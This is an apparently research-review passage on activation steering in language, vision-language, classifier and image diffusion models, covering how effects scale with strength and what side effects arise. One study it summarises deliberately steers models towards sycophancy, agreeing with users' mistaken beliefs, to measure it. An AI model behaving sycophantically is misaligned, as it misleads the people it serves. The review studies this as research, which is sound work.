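"Happy" belongs to the target concept, yet its probability rises to about 32% near α = 2.25 and then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions, and that average increases with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that almost every token's probability has a single peak, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. The exceptions are the target-concept tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities keep rising, and the tokens with the lowest M, whose probabilities keep falling.

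As steering gets stronger, the combined probability of the two joy words rises from 10% to 26%, 87% and then over 99%, following the S-shaped curve that the theory predicts for the concept as a whole. So a concept can become steadily more likely even as the model comes to express it with only one or two words.

The theory also predicts that, for small α, the model's average prediction error on its training text (the cross-entropy) rises by ½α² times a weighted average of the variance of M. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the damage, while the concept's probability at first grows roughly in proportion to α. Modest steering should therefore have a large effect on the concept while doing little damage. The claim that steering always does some damage assumes that the model is perfectly trained, so any change to its predictions makes them worse.

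### Why very large strengths stop adding anything

Real transformers normalise each activation, rescaling it to a roughly standard size, before each layer processes it. This has little effect when α is small, but it limits what a large α can do. For example, if a steering vector of length α is added at right angles to an activation of length 10, and the result is rescaled to length 1, the steered component is 0.45 for α = 5, 0.71 for α = 10, 0.89 for α = 20 and 0.97 for α = 40. It can never exceed 1, and as it approaches 1, the component from the original activation shrinks towards zero.

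Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in the limit of large steering strength, the logits depend only on the steering vector. The model then predicts the same next token for every prompt, and its prediction error stops rising because the prompt no longer affects the output. Because the vector has replaced the input, the output collapses and more strength no longer increases the steering effect.

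They tested the theory on eleven language models with twelve concepts, including joy, evil, mathematics and medicine. For most vectors, they generated 500 texts showing the concept and 500 from an empty prompt, and they usually added the vector at a middle layer. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic" for joy and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Prediction error, measured on a million tokens of web text, was lowest near α = 0, rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, and then levelled off.

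To measure the concept as a whole, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, the most likely token at some strengths was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated before the concept could dominate. The theory was also less accurate at identifying which tokens would dominate. Tokens with the most extreme M did so when the vector was added at the last layer, but generally not when it was added at middle layers, where the rest of the network can still transform it.

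Sampling can make a smooth curve look like a threshold. If steering raises a word's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, the word becomes ten times more likely, but a few hundred completions will probably not contain it at either probability. As steering gets stronger, the measured rate therefore stays at zero and then seems to rise suddenly.

### Measured curves in language models

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, provide the clearest case where an internal score and a behaviour diverge. They had four language models judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. Their steering vector was the difference between average activations on correct and incorrect answers, and they added it three-quarters of the way through the network. One unit of strength was one standard deviation of the activations along the vector's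 direction.

Each unit of steering strength raised the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" by an average of 2.39, and the effect had the right sign in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Random directions had almost no effect (0.0001). But as the strength went from −1 to +1, the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points.

The vector shifted the logit difference on nearly every question but flipped few verdicts, because most answers were far from the decision boundary. If every question had moved by the average amount, a verdict would have flipped only if its unsteered logit difference was between −2.39 and 2.39. On that assumption, about 9% of questions were that close, and on the rest the model favoured one verdict by more than about 11 to 1.

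The slope also depended on which letter meant "correct". The same vector added 1.30 per unit when "A" meant correct and "B" incorrect, but 0.46 when the letters were swapped. Near the end of the network, the slope for the swapped letters became slightly negative. So a slope describes a vector in a particular task and layer, and a low slope doesn't necessarily mean the vector is poor.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, argue more strongly that the effect grows linearly with steering strength. They steered 14 language models towards five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and measured the models' ratings on a moral questionnaire. To make strengths comparable, they set α to −20%, −10%, −5%, 0, 5%, 10% and 20% of the average length of an activation at that layer. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, a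 straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in the ratings (R² ≥ 0.90).

This is weaker evidence of a linear response than it sounds. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one with the steepest response among those that passed the straight-line test, so 68 of 70 means that almost every combination had at least one layer that passed. The threshold is also lenient, since a perfect S-curve that runs from 2% to 98% over those seven strengths has an R² of 0.95 and would pass. Finally, the slope they give for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct implies that ratings changed by only about 0.3 points on a five-point scale at the highest strength, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a small range.

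The study shows that at low strengths, a positive α raises the rating, a negative one lowers it, and more strength has more effect. The slope varies a great deal. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slope for care was almost six times the slope for authority. Further training to follow instructions made the Llama 8B and Mistral models easier to steer, but made the Qwen models two to four times harder to steer.

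### Measured curves in vision-language models

The vision-language results come from models that read pictures and write text, so they test whether a picture in the input changes how the effect grows with steering strength, not whether generated images respond differently to steering. Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, steered AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot using camera images and written instructions. At each decision, the model either writes out some reasoning or acts immediately. It reasoned in 12% of decisions with its usual camera and 3% with a lower, fisheye camera. To steer it, they added the average difference in activations between reasoning and acting to the first output token's activations at one layer.

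| α | Reasoning with the steering vector | Reasoning with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

As expected, the curve is steep at first and flattens once nearly every decision includes reasoning. The ceiling at 100% does not fully explain the flattening, because it also appears on the log-odds scale, where the first unit of α adds about 3.7 to the log-odds of the overall rate and the second adds 2.0. Normalisation could account for the rest, as could variation among the 306 decisions in the test, since those that need little steering change first and the remaining ones need more.

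A strength of 0.5 already produced more reasoning than the usual camera did, so restoring normal behaviour would take less. On a real robot, Oliveira Makowski and colleagues used α = 3. An operator let the unsteered model run first and turned steering on after a failure. The success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4% over about 40 trials. Some of that gain may come from having a second chance, because they didn't test an unsteered or randomly steered second attempt.

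In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the effect grows more slowly at first. They asked models whether an object was in a picture, choosing absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present, and counted a "yes" to an absent object as a hallucination. They trained a classifier on each attention head to distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones, then added the classifier directions in the 12 to 96 heads where the classifiers were most accurate.

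Steering 12 heads of InternVL3-8B at strengths of 5, 10 and 15 gave the same counts of right and wrong answers each time. Liu and colleagues call this saturation, but it looks more like the intervention hadn't reached a threshold, since two more hallucinations appeared at a strength of 20 and steering 96 heads had a large effect. The table gives the results for 96 heads on 50 absent and 50 present objects. Without steering, the rates were 20% for absent objects and 94% for present ones.

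| α | "Yes" to absent objects | "Yes" to present objects |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 6% | 78% |
| −15 | 6% | 90% |
| −10 | 10% | 94% |
| −5 | 16% | 94% |
| 5 | 24% | 96% |
| 10 | 36% | 98% |
| 15 | 50% | 98% |
| 20 | 74% | 98% |

Positive steering strengths (α) made hallucination worse because the classifier directions pointed towards hallucination. Four of the five models in the study needed a negative α, so testing only positive values would have made the method look ineffective.

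The second column of results suggests that lowering α makes the model say "yes" less often to everything. This helps at first because the wrong "yes" answers are closer to the boundary than the right ones. Lowering α from −15 to −20 removes no further hallucinations but makes the model deny the presence of more objects that are there. On a separate test set, the model recognised 92% of the objects present without steering and 73% at −20. At −15, the best setting, hallucinations on the test set fell by 11 percentage points and accuracy by only 1.

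The study also bears somewhat on whether effects add up. Liu and colleagues obscured the visual information with noise, then restored the original activations in selected parts of the network. On average, restoring a group of parts together had about a third of the summed effect of restoring each part alone. Restoring activations is not the same as adding steering vectors, and the sum inevitably counts some effects twice when one part feeds into another. Still, the result is a reason not to expect steering in ten places to have ten times the effect of steering in one.

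### Classifiers and diffusion models

The language theory carries over to an image classifier almost unchanged if the steering happens just before the final layer. That layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so adding αv changes each class's logit by α times a constant, and softmax makes the classes compete. A class that benefits moderately from a "striped" direction, such as "tiger", could therefore gain probability at first, then lose it to "zebra" as α grows. With steering at an earlier layer, the logits would no longer change linearly with α. Kim and colleagues' slope-based score doesn't measure any of these effects.

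The steering effect should also have a cap in CLIP, as it does in transformers that write text, because CLIP compares only the directions of its image and word vectors, not their lengths. This fits Joseph and colleagues' finding that raising the clamp value above 150 had no further effect.

The best-known claim of linearity in diffusion models concerns the U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a small grid of activations and then expands it again. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon et al., 2022) claimed that changes at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, scale and add, so that a larger change produces more of an attribute and the sum of two changes produces both attributes. These are the second and third meanings of "linear", the demanding ones.

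A proportional effect is more plausible for pictures than for yes-or-no answers, because a smile can widen by degrees but a "yes" has no degrees. Measurements of the pictures might therefore rise in a nearly straight line where a text model's answers switch abruptly, even if the two models' internal scores behave identically. But a row of pictures with increasingly wide smiles shows only that the effect increases. Showing that it is proportional requires measuring the smile at evenly spaced strengths. Testing whether effects add up requires comparing the combined change in each attribute with the sum of the separate changes.

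Each denoising step can amplify or shrink an earlier change to the picture. Over 20 steps, a change made at the start shrinks to 12% of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9, and grows almost sevenfold if each step multiplies it by 1.1. The final change is still proportional to α if these factors are fixed, but not if they depend on the size of the change. For instance, the model might remove a faint trace of a hat as noise but complete a more definite one into a whole hat. Steering at every step adds a new change each time, so it has a much larger total effect than steering once at the same α.

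The way diffusion models follow prompts can also multiply the steering strength. If the model multiplies the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt by five, a change made to both predictions stays roughly the same size, while a change made only to the prompted prediction becomes about five times as large. Adding the change to the prompted prediction and subtracting it from the unprompted one makes it about nine times as large.

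Steering a language model can affect a diffusion model that it feeds into. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues clamped neurons in DualVLN, a navigation model in which a diffusion model produces the movements. Setting neurons associated with "forward" to 10 and those associated with turning to −10 increased forward movements by 3.2% and cut left turns by 19.3%, but cut right turns by only 0.8%. They tested only one strength, over five episodes, so the result doesn't show how the effect changes with strength.

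### How far the strength can go

The usable range of steering strengths runs from the lowest with a clear effect to the highest at which the output still works. Its limits can differ widely between models of the same kind. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four language models towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They scaled every vector to length one and added it at three neighbouring layers while the model wrote its reply.

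Mistral 7B broke down at α = 6 and Llama 3.1 8B at α = 20, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini still produced scorable answers at 28, although most of Phi's hit the length limit. Much of the difference may come from the size of each model's activations. According to Yu and colleagues, activation lengths vary between models by orders of magnitude, so the same α can be a relatively small change in one model and a very large one in another.

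The strengths a study tests can also miss the usable range. Three AI judges all found significantly more sycophancy on factual questions in Mistral at α = 2.5, but none did in Llama at α = 6. The next strength Sharma and colleagues tried was 20, by which point Llama's text had broken down. A strength between 6 and 20 may work, but they did not test one.

Measuring α relative to activation length removes part of the problem. When α was at most 20% of that length, Yu and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in 11 models. At 40%, the largest drop was 5.2 points. Most instruction-trained models hardly changed even then, but one of them scored about 26% without steering, close to guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall. These results come from steering at one position before a one-token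 answer. Steering every token of a long reply gives errors more chances to build up, so 20% might be too much there.

| Study | What it measured | Unit of strength | Shape of the response | Where problems appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues | Text showing the concept | Average difference | Mostly S-shaped | High α, where the prompt stops mattering |
| Jang and colleagues | Logit difference | Standard deviation | Steady slope, few changed verdicts | Not tested beyond ±1 |
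| Yu and colleagues | Questionnaire rating | Share of activation length | Nearly straight up to 20% | Larger losses in some models at 30–40% |
| Oliveira Makowski and colleagues | Decisions with reasoning | Average difference | Steep, then flat | None reported up to 4 |
| Liu and colleagues | "Yes" to absent objects | Standard deviation in each head | Flat or slow, then steep | −20, where real objects go unrecognised |
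| Sharma and colleagues | Sycophantic answers | Vector of length one | Differs between models | From 6 in Mistral and 20 in Llama |

The straight, S-shaped and threshold-like responses in the table could all be parts of one curve. Tests at low strengths cover only a short, nearly straight piece of it. Counts of yes-or-no decisions change little until answers reach the boundary between yes and no, and tests at high enough strengths show the curve leveling off at the top. The language and vision-language results don't require different explanations, and the variation within each group is at least as large as any difference between them.

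The limits are harder to compare, because a fall in MMLU scores, a truncated reply and an unrecognised object are different kinds of failure. A fair comparison between text and images would express α as a share of activation length in both, steer the same proportion of positions, and measure the concept separately from output quality. This comparison is easiest in models that generate both text and images from shared weights. In one such model, text breaks down at a lower relative strength than images do.

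## Side effects in each kind of model

Steering often changes more than the researcher intended, even at strengths well below those at which the output breaks down. It can make the output worse in general, change behaviours unrelated to the target, or change concepts close to the target. The table illustrates these three kinds of side effect with examples, some of them invented.

| Side effect | Text | Class prediction | Picture | Answer about an image |
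|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of general quality | Repetition, or more wrong answers in an exam | Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures | Blur or distorted shapes | Repetition, or a lower score in a visual exam |
| Change in an unrelated behaviour | A vector for politeness changes how many examples the model gives | Removing the influence of pasted words makes the model worse at recognising mushrooms | Removing a cartoon dog changes the lighting | A vector for caution makes the model miscount objects |
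| Change in a related concept | A vector for thoroughness adds caveats | Removing "hurdle" weakens "stripes", so a zebra looks more like a horse | Removing Snoopy alters other cartoon dogs | A vector for clarifying questions makes the model query clear ones |

The line between related and unrelated side effects is a matter of judgement, and some side effects are welcome. Someone who steers an image generator away from nudity may be glad if it also produces fewer violent images. Each kind of side effect needs its own test, because a model's tone can change completely while its exam score stays the same.

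### Side effects among 67 behaviours

The most thorough measurements come from language models. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B and rated the replies on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies. For each behaviour they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it to every token at one middle layer. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors for the three models, respectively.

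They ran each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four replies per strength. Another language model then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They chose strengths at which the text stayed fluent and varied, so the side effects are not just early signs of collapse. Each model's results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each rated one.

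Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the rating for giving examples by 0.92. In a small control test, random vectors changed ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

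About 64% of the variation in the matrix of effects lies along a single axis, from elaborate replies to terse ones. Vectors at the elaborate end increase initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help, and vectors at the terse end reduce all three. Reply length accounts for at most 19% of the effects. The judge's rating tendencies don't seem to explain the pattern either, because the strongest common pattern in ratings of unsteered replies covers at most 10% of the variation.

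Side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but the vector for disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects went in opposite directions.

The usual way to guess at side effects is to check how much two vectors overlap, but the overlap of A with B is the same as that of B with A, so it can't predict this asymmetry. The cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement explained 23%. Researchers sometimes treat a new vector as safe if it has little overlap with the direction for refusal. In three versions of a test on Gemma-3-4B, the correlation between that overlap and the actual effect on refusal was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.24, so low overlap is weak evidence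 that a vector is safe.

### How well one can forecast them

Ong and colleagues made their own forecasts of side effects, using separate vectors to steer a behaviour and to detect it. Steering adds a vector v for one behaviour at a middle layer. A linear probe r, trained on ordinary replies, detects another behaviour four or five layers later. A matrix W, also trained on ordinary replies, predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast side effect is the dot product (Wv)·r, which can be computed without steering the model.

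A small example shows how this can make side effects asymmetric. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, and the vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are at right angles, so an overlap check predicts no side effects. But if the probe for A is (1, −0.5) and the probe for B is (0.5, 1), steering A raises B by 0.5, while steering B lowers A by 0.5.

| Method | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
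|---|---|
| Overlap between steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Forecast from ordinary replies | 0.27–0.39 |
| Copying the measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.32–0.52 |
| Estimated ceiling, given measurement noise | 0.79–0.91 |

The ranges cover three models and two ways of holding out data, and include only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes detected well. The forecasts were better at predicting the direction of a side effect. For the 10% of side effects that the method ranked highest, it got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

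The size of a side effect depends more on which behaviour is rated than on which is steered. The rated behaviour alone explains 34–49% of the variation in size, and the steered behaviour 5–15%. Some behaviours change easily. In Gemma-3-4B, the vectors for explaining policy, making code more secure and giving minimal answers each changed initiative by at least 0.9 points. Researchers can identify the largest side effects better from each behaviour's sensitivity than from the forecast, but they can measure that sensitivity only by steering.

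Ong and colleagues conclude that side effects are largely predictable before steering. I think their numbers support only a weaker claim, that the forecast is useful for choosing which behaviours to test first and estimating which way they will probably move, but can't replace the test. The ratings are also uncertain. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the researcher's agreement with the judge met the study's standard for only four of them.

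### General ability, and questions in disguise

A model can become more thorough or more terse without making more mistakes, so researchers need to test separately for lost ability. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered language models towards eight behaviours, such as refusal, then gave them four standard tests of reading, knowledge and language understanding. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two Llama 2 chat models.

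| Model and source of the vector | RACE | MMLU | OpenBookQA | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, difference of means | −0.3 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| 7B, linear classifier | −9.6 | −5.3 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| 7B, main axis of variation | −20.4 | −14.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| 13B, difference of means | −0.4 | +2.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| 13B, linear classifier | −3.0 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| 13B, main axis of variation | −4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

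The difference of means did almost no damage, but Ding and colleagues used it at a strength of 1 and the other two methods at 20, so the results aren't a clean comparison of directions. They chose these strengths mainly for their effect on the target behaviour, while trying to keep the model coherent, and didn't use the four tests to choose them. Weaker settings might have avoided much of the loss. The methods that did more damage also didn't always give more control. In the 7B model, steering along the main axis of variation lowered the average probability of the desired answer on the hallucination task from 0.59 to 0.36.

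Ding and colleagues also kept each vector and strength fixed while changing how they posed the question. Giving the model a role, or numbering the options instead of lettering them, changed the probability of the desired answer by between −0.15 and +0.13. Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of characters, seemed to lower the probability most. With the difference-of-means vector for hallucination in the 7B model, it fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

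The models probably couldn't read the questions in Base64. In all 16 combinations of model, method and behaviour in the main comparison, the probability under Base64 was between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two options would give. This explanation is simpler than the paper's interpretation that the steering is brittle.

The benchmark's robustness score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it is the steered result under stress divided by the steered result without stress. It also tends to be higher when steering is weak. Only one of eight combinations passed the robustness test for refusal. This was difference of means in Gemma-7B, which fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of its score. The same method in the 7B Llama model fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed with 66%, although both ended at chance.

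*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes another approach, COAST, which looks for the least disruptive change that brings an activation close enough to the chosen direction without changing the activation's length. It estimates how disruptive a change would be from how the model's activations are usually distributed, instead of treating changes in all directions as equally disruptive.

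### Classifiers that lose a concept they need

In image classifiers, researchers often steer to remove something, such as the influence of misleading text. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits behind this influence in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. A circuit is a small set of connections between a network's components that is enough to perform a particular task. For each component in a circuit, they computed the difference between its mean activations on pictures with and without a pasted word. They then removed that direction from the patches whose activations had a positive projection onto it.

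| Pasted text | Attacks that succeed, before and after | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Frame-like (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The loss of 1.2 to 1.4 points for large and small text is close to the 0.7 points that Joseph and colleagues lost when they ablated SAE features for the same purpose. The loss for bezel text is much larger, at 7.2 points, and Żukowska and colleagues think this is because bezel text intrudes more on the picture.

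Overall accuracy doesn't show which pictures the model now gets wrong. Across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a fall from 57.0% to 55.8% could mean that the model is slightly worse on every class or that it no longer recognises 21 typical classes at all. The first classes to check would be those in which text is a useful clue, such as book jackets and street signs.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) discuss this danger in *Reactive Model Correction*. A classifier may learn to recognise horses partly by the hurdles in the background. A correction method called Projective ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation) finds the direction for hurdles and sets each activation's component along it to the average for pictures without hurdles. But hurdles have stripes, and the model needs stripes to tell zebras from horses. If the hurdle and stripe directions have a cosine of 0.6, ablating "hurdle" from an activation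 with 5 units of "stripes" leaves 3.2 units of "stripes".

Side effects are worse when the steering direction is badly estimated. Bareeva and colleagues added artefacts (misleading features, such as a green box) to pictures and compared the real change in activations with the directions that different methods had found. Directions from linear classifiers had a cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.34 with the real change. Pattern-based directions, which describe how activations vary with the artefact, reached 0.47 to 0.82. Removing a poorly aligned direction leaves much of the artefact in place and also removes other information.

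They solve this by applying the correction only when the model predicts a class that the artefact affects, or when a detector finds the artefact in the picture. In tests on artificial birds and photographs of skin lesions, this reduced the damage while keeping the model's reliance on the artefacts low.

These tests don't settle the zebra problem, because no bird or skin condition legitimately depends on a green box or a reflection of light. The usual test of ClArC methods has the same limitation. In the setup that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes, an artefact such as a watermark or rounded corners appears in only one class. A direct test would need a concept that is misleading for one class and essential for another, with accuracy reported for each.

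### Image generators

Steering only some parts of a picture can limit side effects, an option that a class prediction does not offer. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) does this automatically. It steers the cross-attention layers of diffusion models, where the prompt influences each patch of the picture. To remove a concept, it measures the concept's component in each patch and subtracts a proportional amount, leaving the patch unchanged if the component is negative. A fixed amount would be harder to choose, because removing the anger from "a furious man" takes a larger subtraction than removing it from "an angry man".

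In Stable Diffusion XL, the component along a vector for Snoopy was high in the patches that became Snoopy and low throughout pictures of Pikachu and an ordinary dog. If the vector had represented dogs or cartoons in general, the component would have been high in one of the other pictures. Gaintseva and colleagues report that the method preserves unrelated content. The Snoopy example suggests why, although it covers only one layer and one denoising step. *SHIFT* shows that steering isn't always this precise, because some of its methods for removing Snoopy also changed pictures of other characters.

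Broader concepts are harder to confine to a few patches. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to steer Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 away from unsafe images. Their method, SafeDIG, first learns from six categories, including violence and self-harm. It then adapts to a seventh, sexual content, by adjusting the part of the SAE that reconstructs activations. They measured all seven categories afterwards, which tests for effects on related concepts.

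In Flux.1, the full method reduced the share of unsafe pictures on that test from 24.7% to 11.5%, with a drop in every category. But the results depended heavily on where the method steered the model. The table shows results for simpler versions that always steer in one part of the model, after adaptation to sexual content.

| Where Xue and colleagues steered Flux.1 | Unsafe pictures, sexual prompts | Unsafe pictures, all prompts | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
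|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.5% | 24.7% | – | – |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 1.4 | 26.6 |
| Middle blocks | 11.8% | 18.9% | 6.4 | 27.2 |
| Late blocks | 14.7% | 24.4% | 11.9 | 27.4 |

In the late blocks, adaptation to sexual content reduced unsafe pictures in that category from 15.9% to 14.7%, but raised the overall share of unsafe pictures from 21.8% to 24.4%, undoing nearly all the benefit of steering there. Unsafe pictures were still slightly rarer than without steering, but more prompts produced at least one in ten attempts (60%, compared with 54%).

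FID was much worse for late steering than for steering the text encoder, but the CLIP score was slightly better, so someone who checked only how well the pictures matched their prompts would see no loss of quality. Removing unsafe content also changes what the pictures show, which can raise FID, so a higher FID doesn't necessarily mean the pictures look worse. You also can't tell from either score which harmless subjects have changed. If a vector against nudity also altered every picture of a beach, an average over thousands of prompts might hardly change.

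Xue and colleagues also compared two ways of using the SAE. One replaces part of the activation with the SAE's reconstruction of a safe activation, and the other pushes the activation away from harmful features. At high strengths, replacement raised FID more sharply than pushing did, especially in the late blocks.

### Answers about images

With vision-language models, researchers can hold a picture fixed and check whether steering changes only the answers it should. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, gave three models 900 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures, such as questions with a false premise. To make the models decline more often, they added a steering vector, the difference between a model's mean activations on questions it had declined and on questions it had answered. They tested the vector alone and with six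 versions of an instruction about when to refuse.

Refusals became more common in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. But only 43–82% of the new refusals cited the right reason, a lack of visual evidence. On 1.7–6.1% of the questions, an answer became a generic refusal with no clear reason. On another 2.0–4.9%, the vector made the model answer a question it had previously declined. The overall refusal rate doesn't show these reversals, because the new refusals outnumber them.

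The controls show that the increase in refusals depended on which vector was used. Suresh and colleagues also tested a random vector of the same length and a vector computed after shuffling the labels "answered" and "declined". Neither clearly raised refusals, and the real vector's effect was 4.9 to 11.9 points larger than that of the control vectors. The researchers tested only one control vector of each type per model, so the results don't show how much the effects of random vectors vary.

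None of the steered models declined any of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU, an exam with questions about images, changed by at most 0.46 points. The picture requests were meant to detect unwanted refusals, but this test is very easy to pass. Versions of the same models that had gone through certain kinds of further training also described every picture, even though they declined 84–95% of the unanswerable questions. A model could therefore become much too reluctant to answer specific questions and still pass.

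*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, between ambiguous and clear questions about pictures. If a picture shows several men, a model asked "What is the man holding?" should ask which man or answer for each. If it shows only one man, the model should just answer. An instruction combined with a steering vector produced the careful response to 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but also to 66.3% of clear ones. Some of the careful responses to clear questions come from the instruction, so the 66.3% doesn't measure the effect of steering alone.

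Riedler and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions and reversed the vector for the others. Careful responses fell to 17.0% of clear questions and 73.6% of ambiguous ones. Researchers used a similar remedy in the horse and Snoopy examples, intervening only when they detected the concept. The detector's accuracy limits how well this works. On one of the two datasets, the classifier was right 77% of the time, and its mistakes coincided with most of the remaining errors.

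A careful response can still be wrong about the picture. When people checked each model's replies to 50 ambiguous questions, they found 9 to 16 per model that considered several possibilities but contained factual errors. Some of those errors might have occurred without steering. Liu and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy when strong steering against hallucination made a model overlook objects that were present.

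### Whether pictures really have fewer side effects

Steering can reduce output quality and change related concepts in both text and image models. The evidence that it also changes unrelated behaviours is much stronger for language models. This could mean that steering vectors are more precise in image models, or that researchers test those models for fewer side effects.

Studies that measure only a few behaviours can miss side effects. Ong and colleagues found that a vector affects between 33% and 50% of other behaviours. If they had checked only two, and if the effects were independent, they would have found no side effects for 25–45% of their vectors. Żukowska and colleagues track a single accuracy figure for ordinary pictures, and Xue and colleagues track two measures of image quality. Xue and colleagues' results also support this concern, because they found an unwanted effect on other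 categories once they measured seven of them.

Steering might still have fewer side effects in pictures. Patch-by-patch steering can avoid directly changing most of a picture, whereas Ong and colleagues added their vectors to every token. The concepts also differ in scope, since thoroughness affects nearly everything about a reply, while Snoopy is one character in one part of a picture. A fairer comparison would compare thoroughness with a broad visual quality such as lighting or realism, and rate each picture on dozens of other attributes. Until someone does this, the shorter list of known side effects in images is not evidence that steering is more precise there.

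Forecasting side effects is also further along in language models. The nearest equivalent for diffusion models is a score that SafeDIG computes before training its SAEs. The score predicts where in the model steering will work reliably, but not which other concepts will change. It is based partly on how well the difference between safe and unsafe activations matches the category of harm and how stable the change would be.

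Much of the method needed to forecast side effects already exists for image classifiers. Kim and colleagues' concept scores use the slope of a class's logit along a concept direction, which predicts how a small amount of steering would change that logit. Computing this slope for every class would forecast side effects across all classes without a judge, and researchers could check the forecast by steering and recording the logits. Diffusion models would be harder because the forecast would have to account for the change through many denoising steps, and someone would still have to rate the pictures.

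## Whether differences come from the modality or from how the model generates

Most language models write token by token and most image generators use diffusion, so a difference in how they respond to steering could come from the modality or from the way the model generates. Suppose the usable range is 10 units in a token-by-token language model and 30 in an image diffusion model. Either the modality or the generation process could explain the whole gap of 20, or they could have opposite effects, with one adding 40 and the other subtracting 20.

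To separate the effects of modality from those of the generation method, researchers need diffusion language models and autoregressive image generators, which are less common. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four diffusion language models in *Steering Without Breaking*. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steered a diffusion image generator (Z-Image) and an autoregressive one (Infinity) in *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering*.

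| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Turner and colleagues, and most other work on language models | Zhou and colleagues (MDLM, SEDD, LLaDA, DREAM) |
| Images | Zeng and colleagues (UniAR, Emu3.5, Liquid); Chrabąszcz and colleagues (Infinity) | Surkov and colleagues; *SHIFT*; Chrabąszcz and colleagues (Z-Image) |

Cells in the same row share a modality, and cells in the same column share a generation process. Most comparisons of text with images change both, because they compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. Models in the same column can also generate differently. For example, Infinity predicts an image in stages from coarse to fine, with many tokens per stage, which makes it a little like a diffusion model.

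### Activation Transport

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, used one method on both language models and image diffusion models. Activation Transport (AcT) draws on optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Its main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on a source set, such as toxic sentences, and a target set, such as non-toxic ones. Average the activations over tokens or image positions, so that each example gives one number for each entry of the activation.
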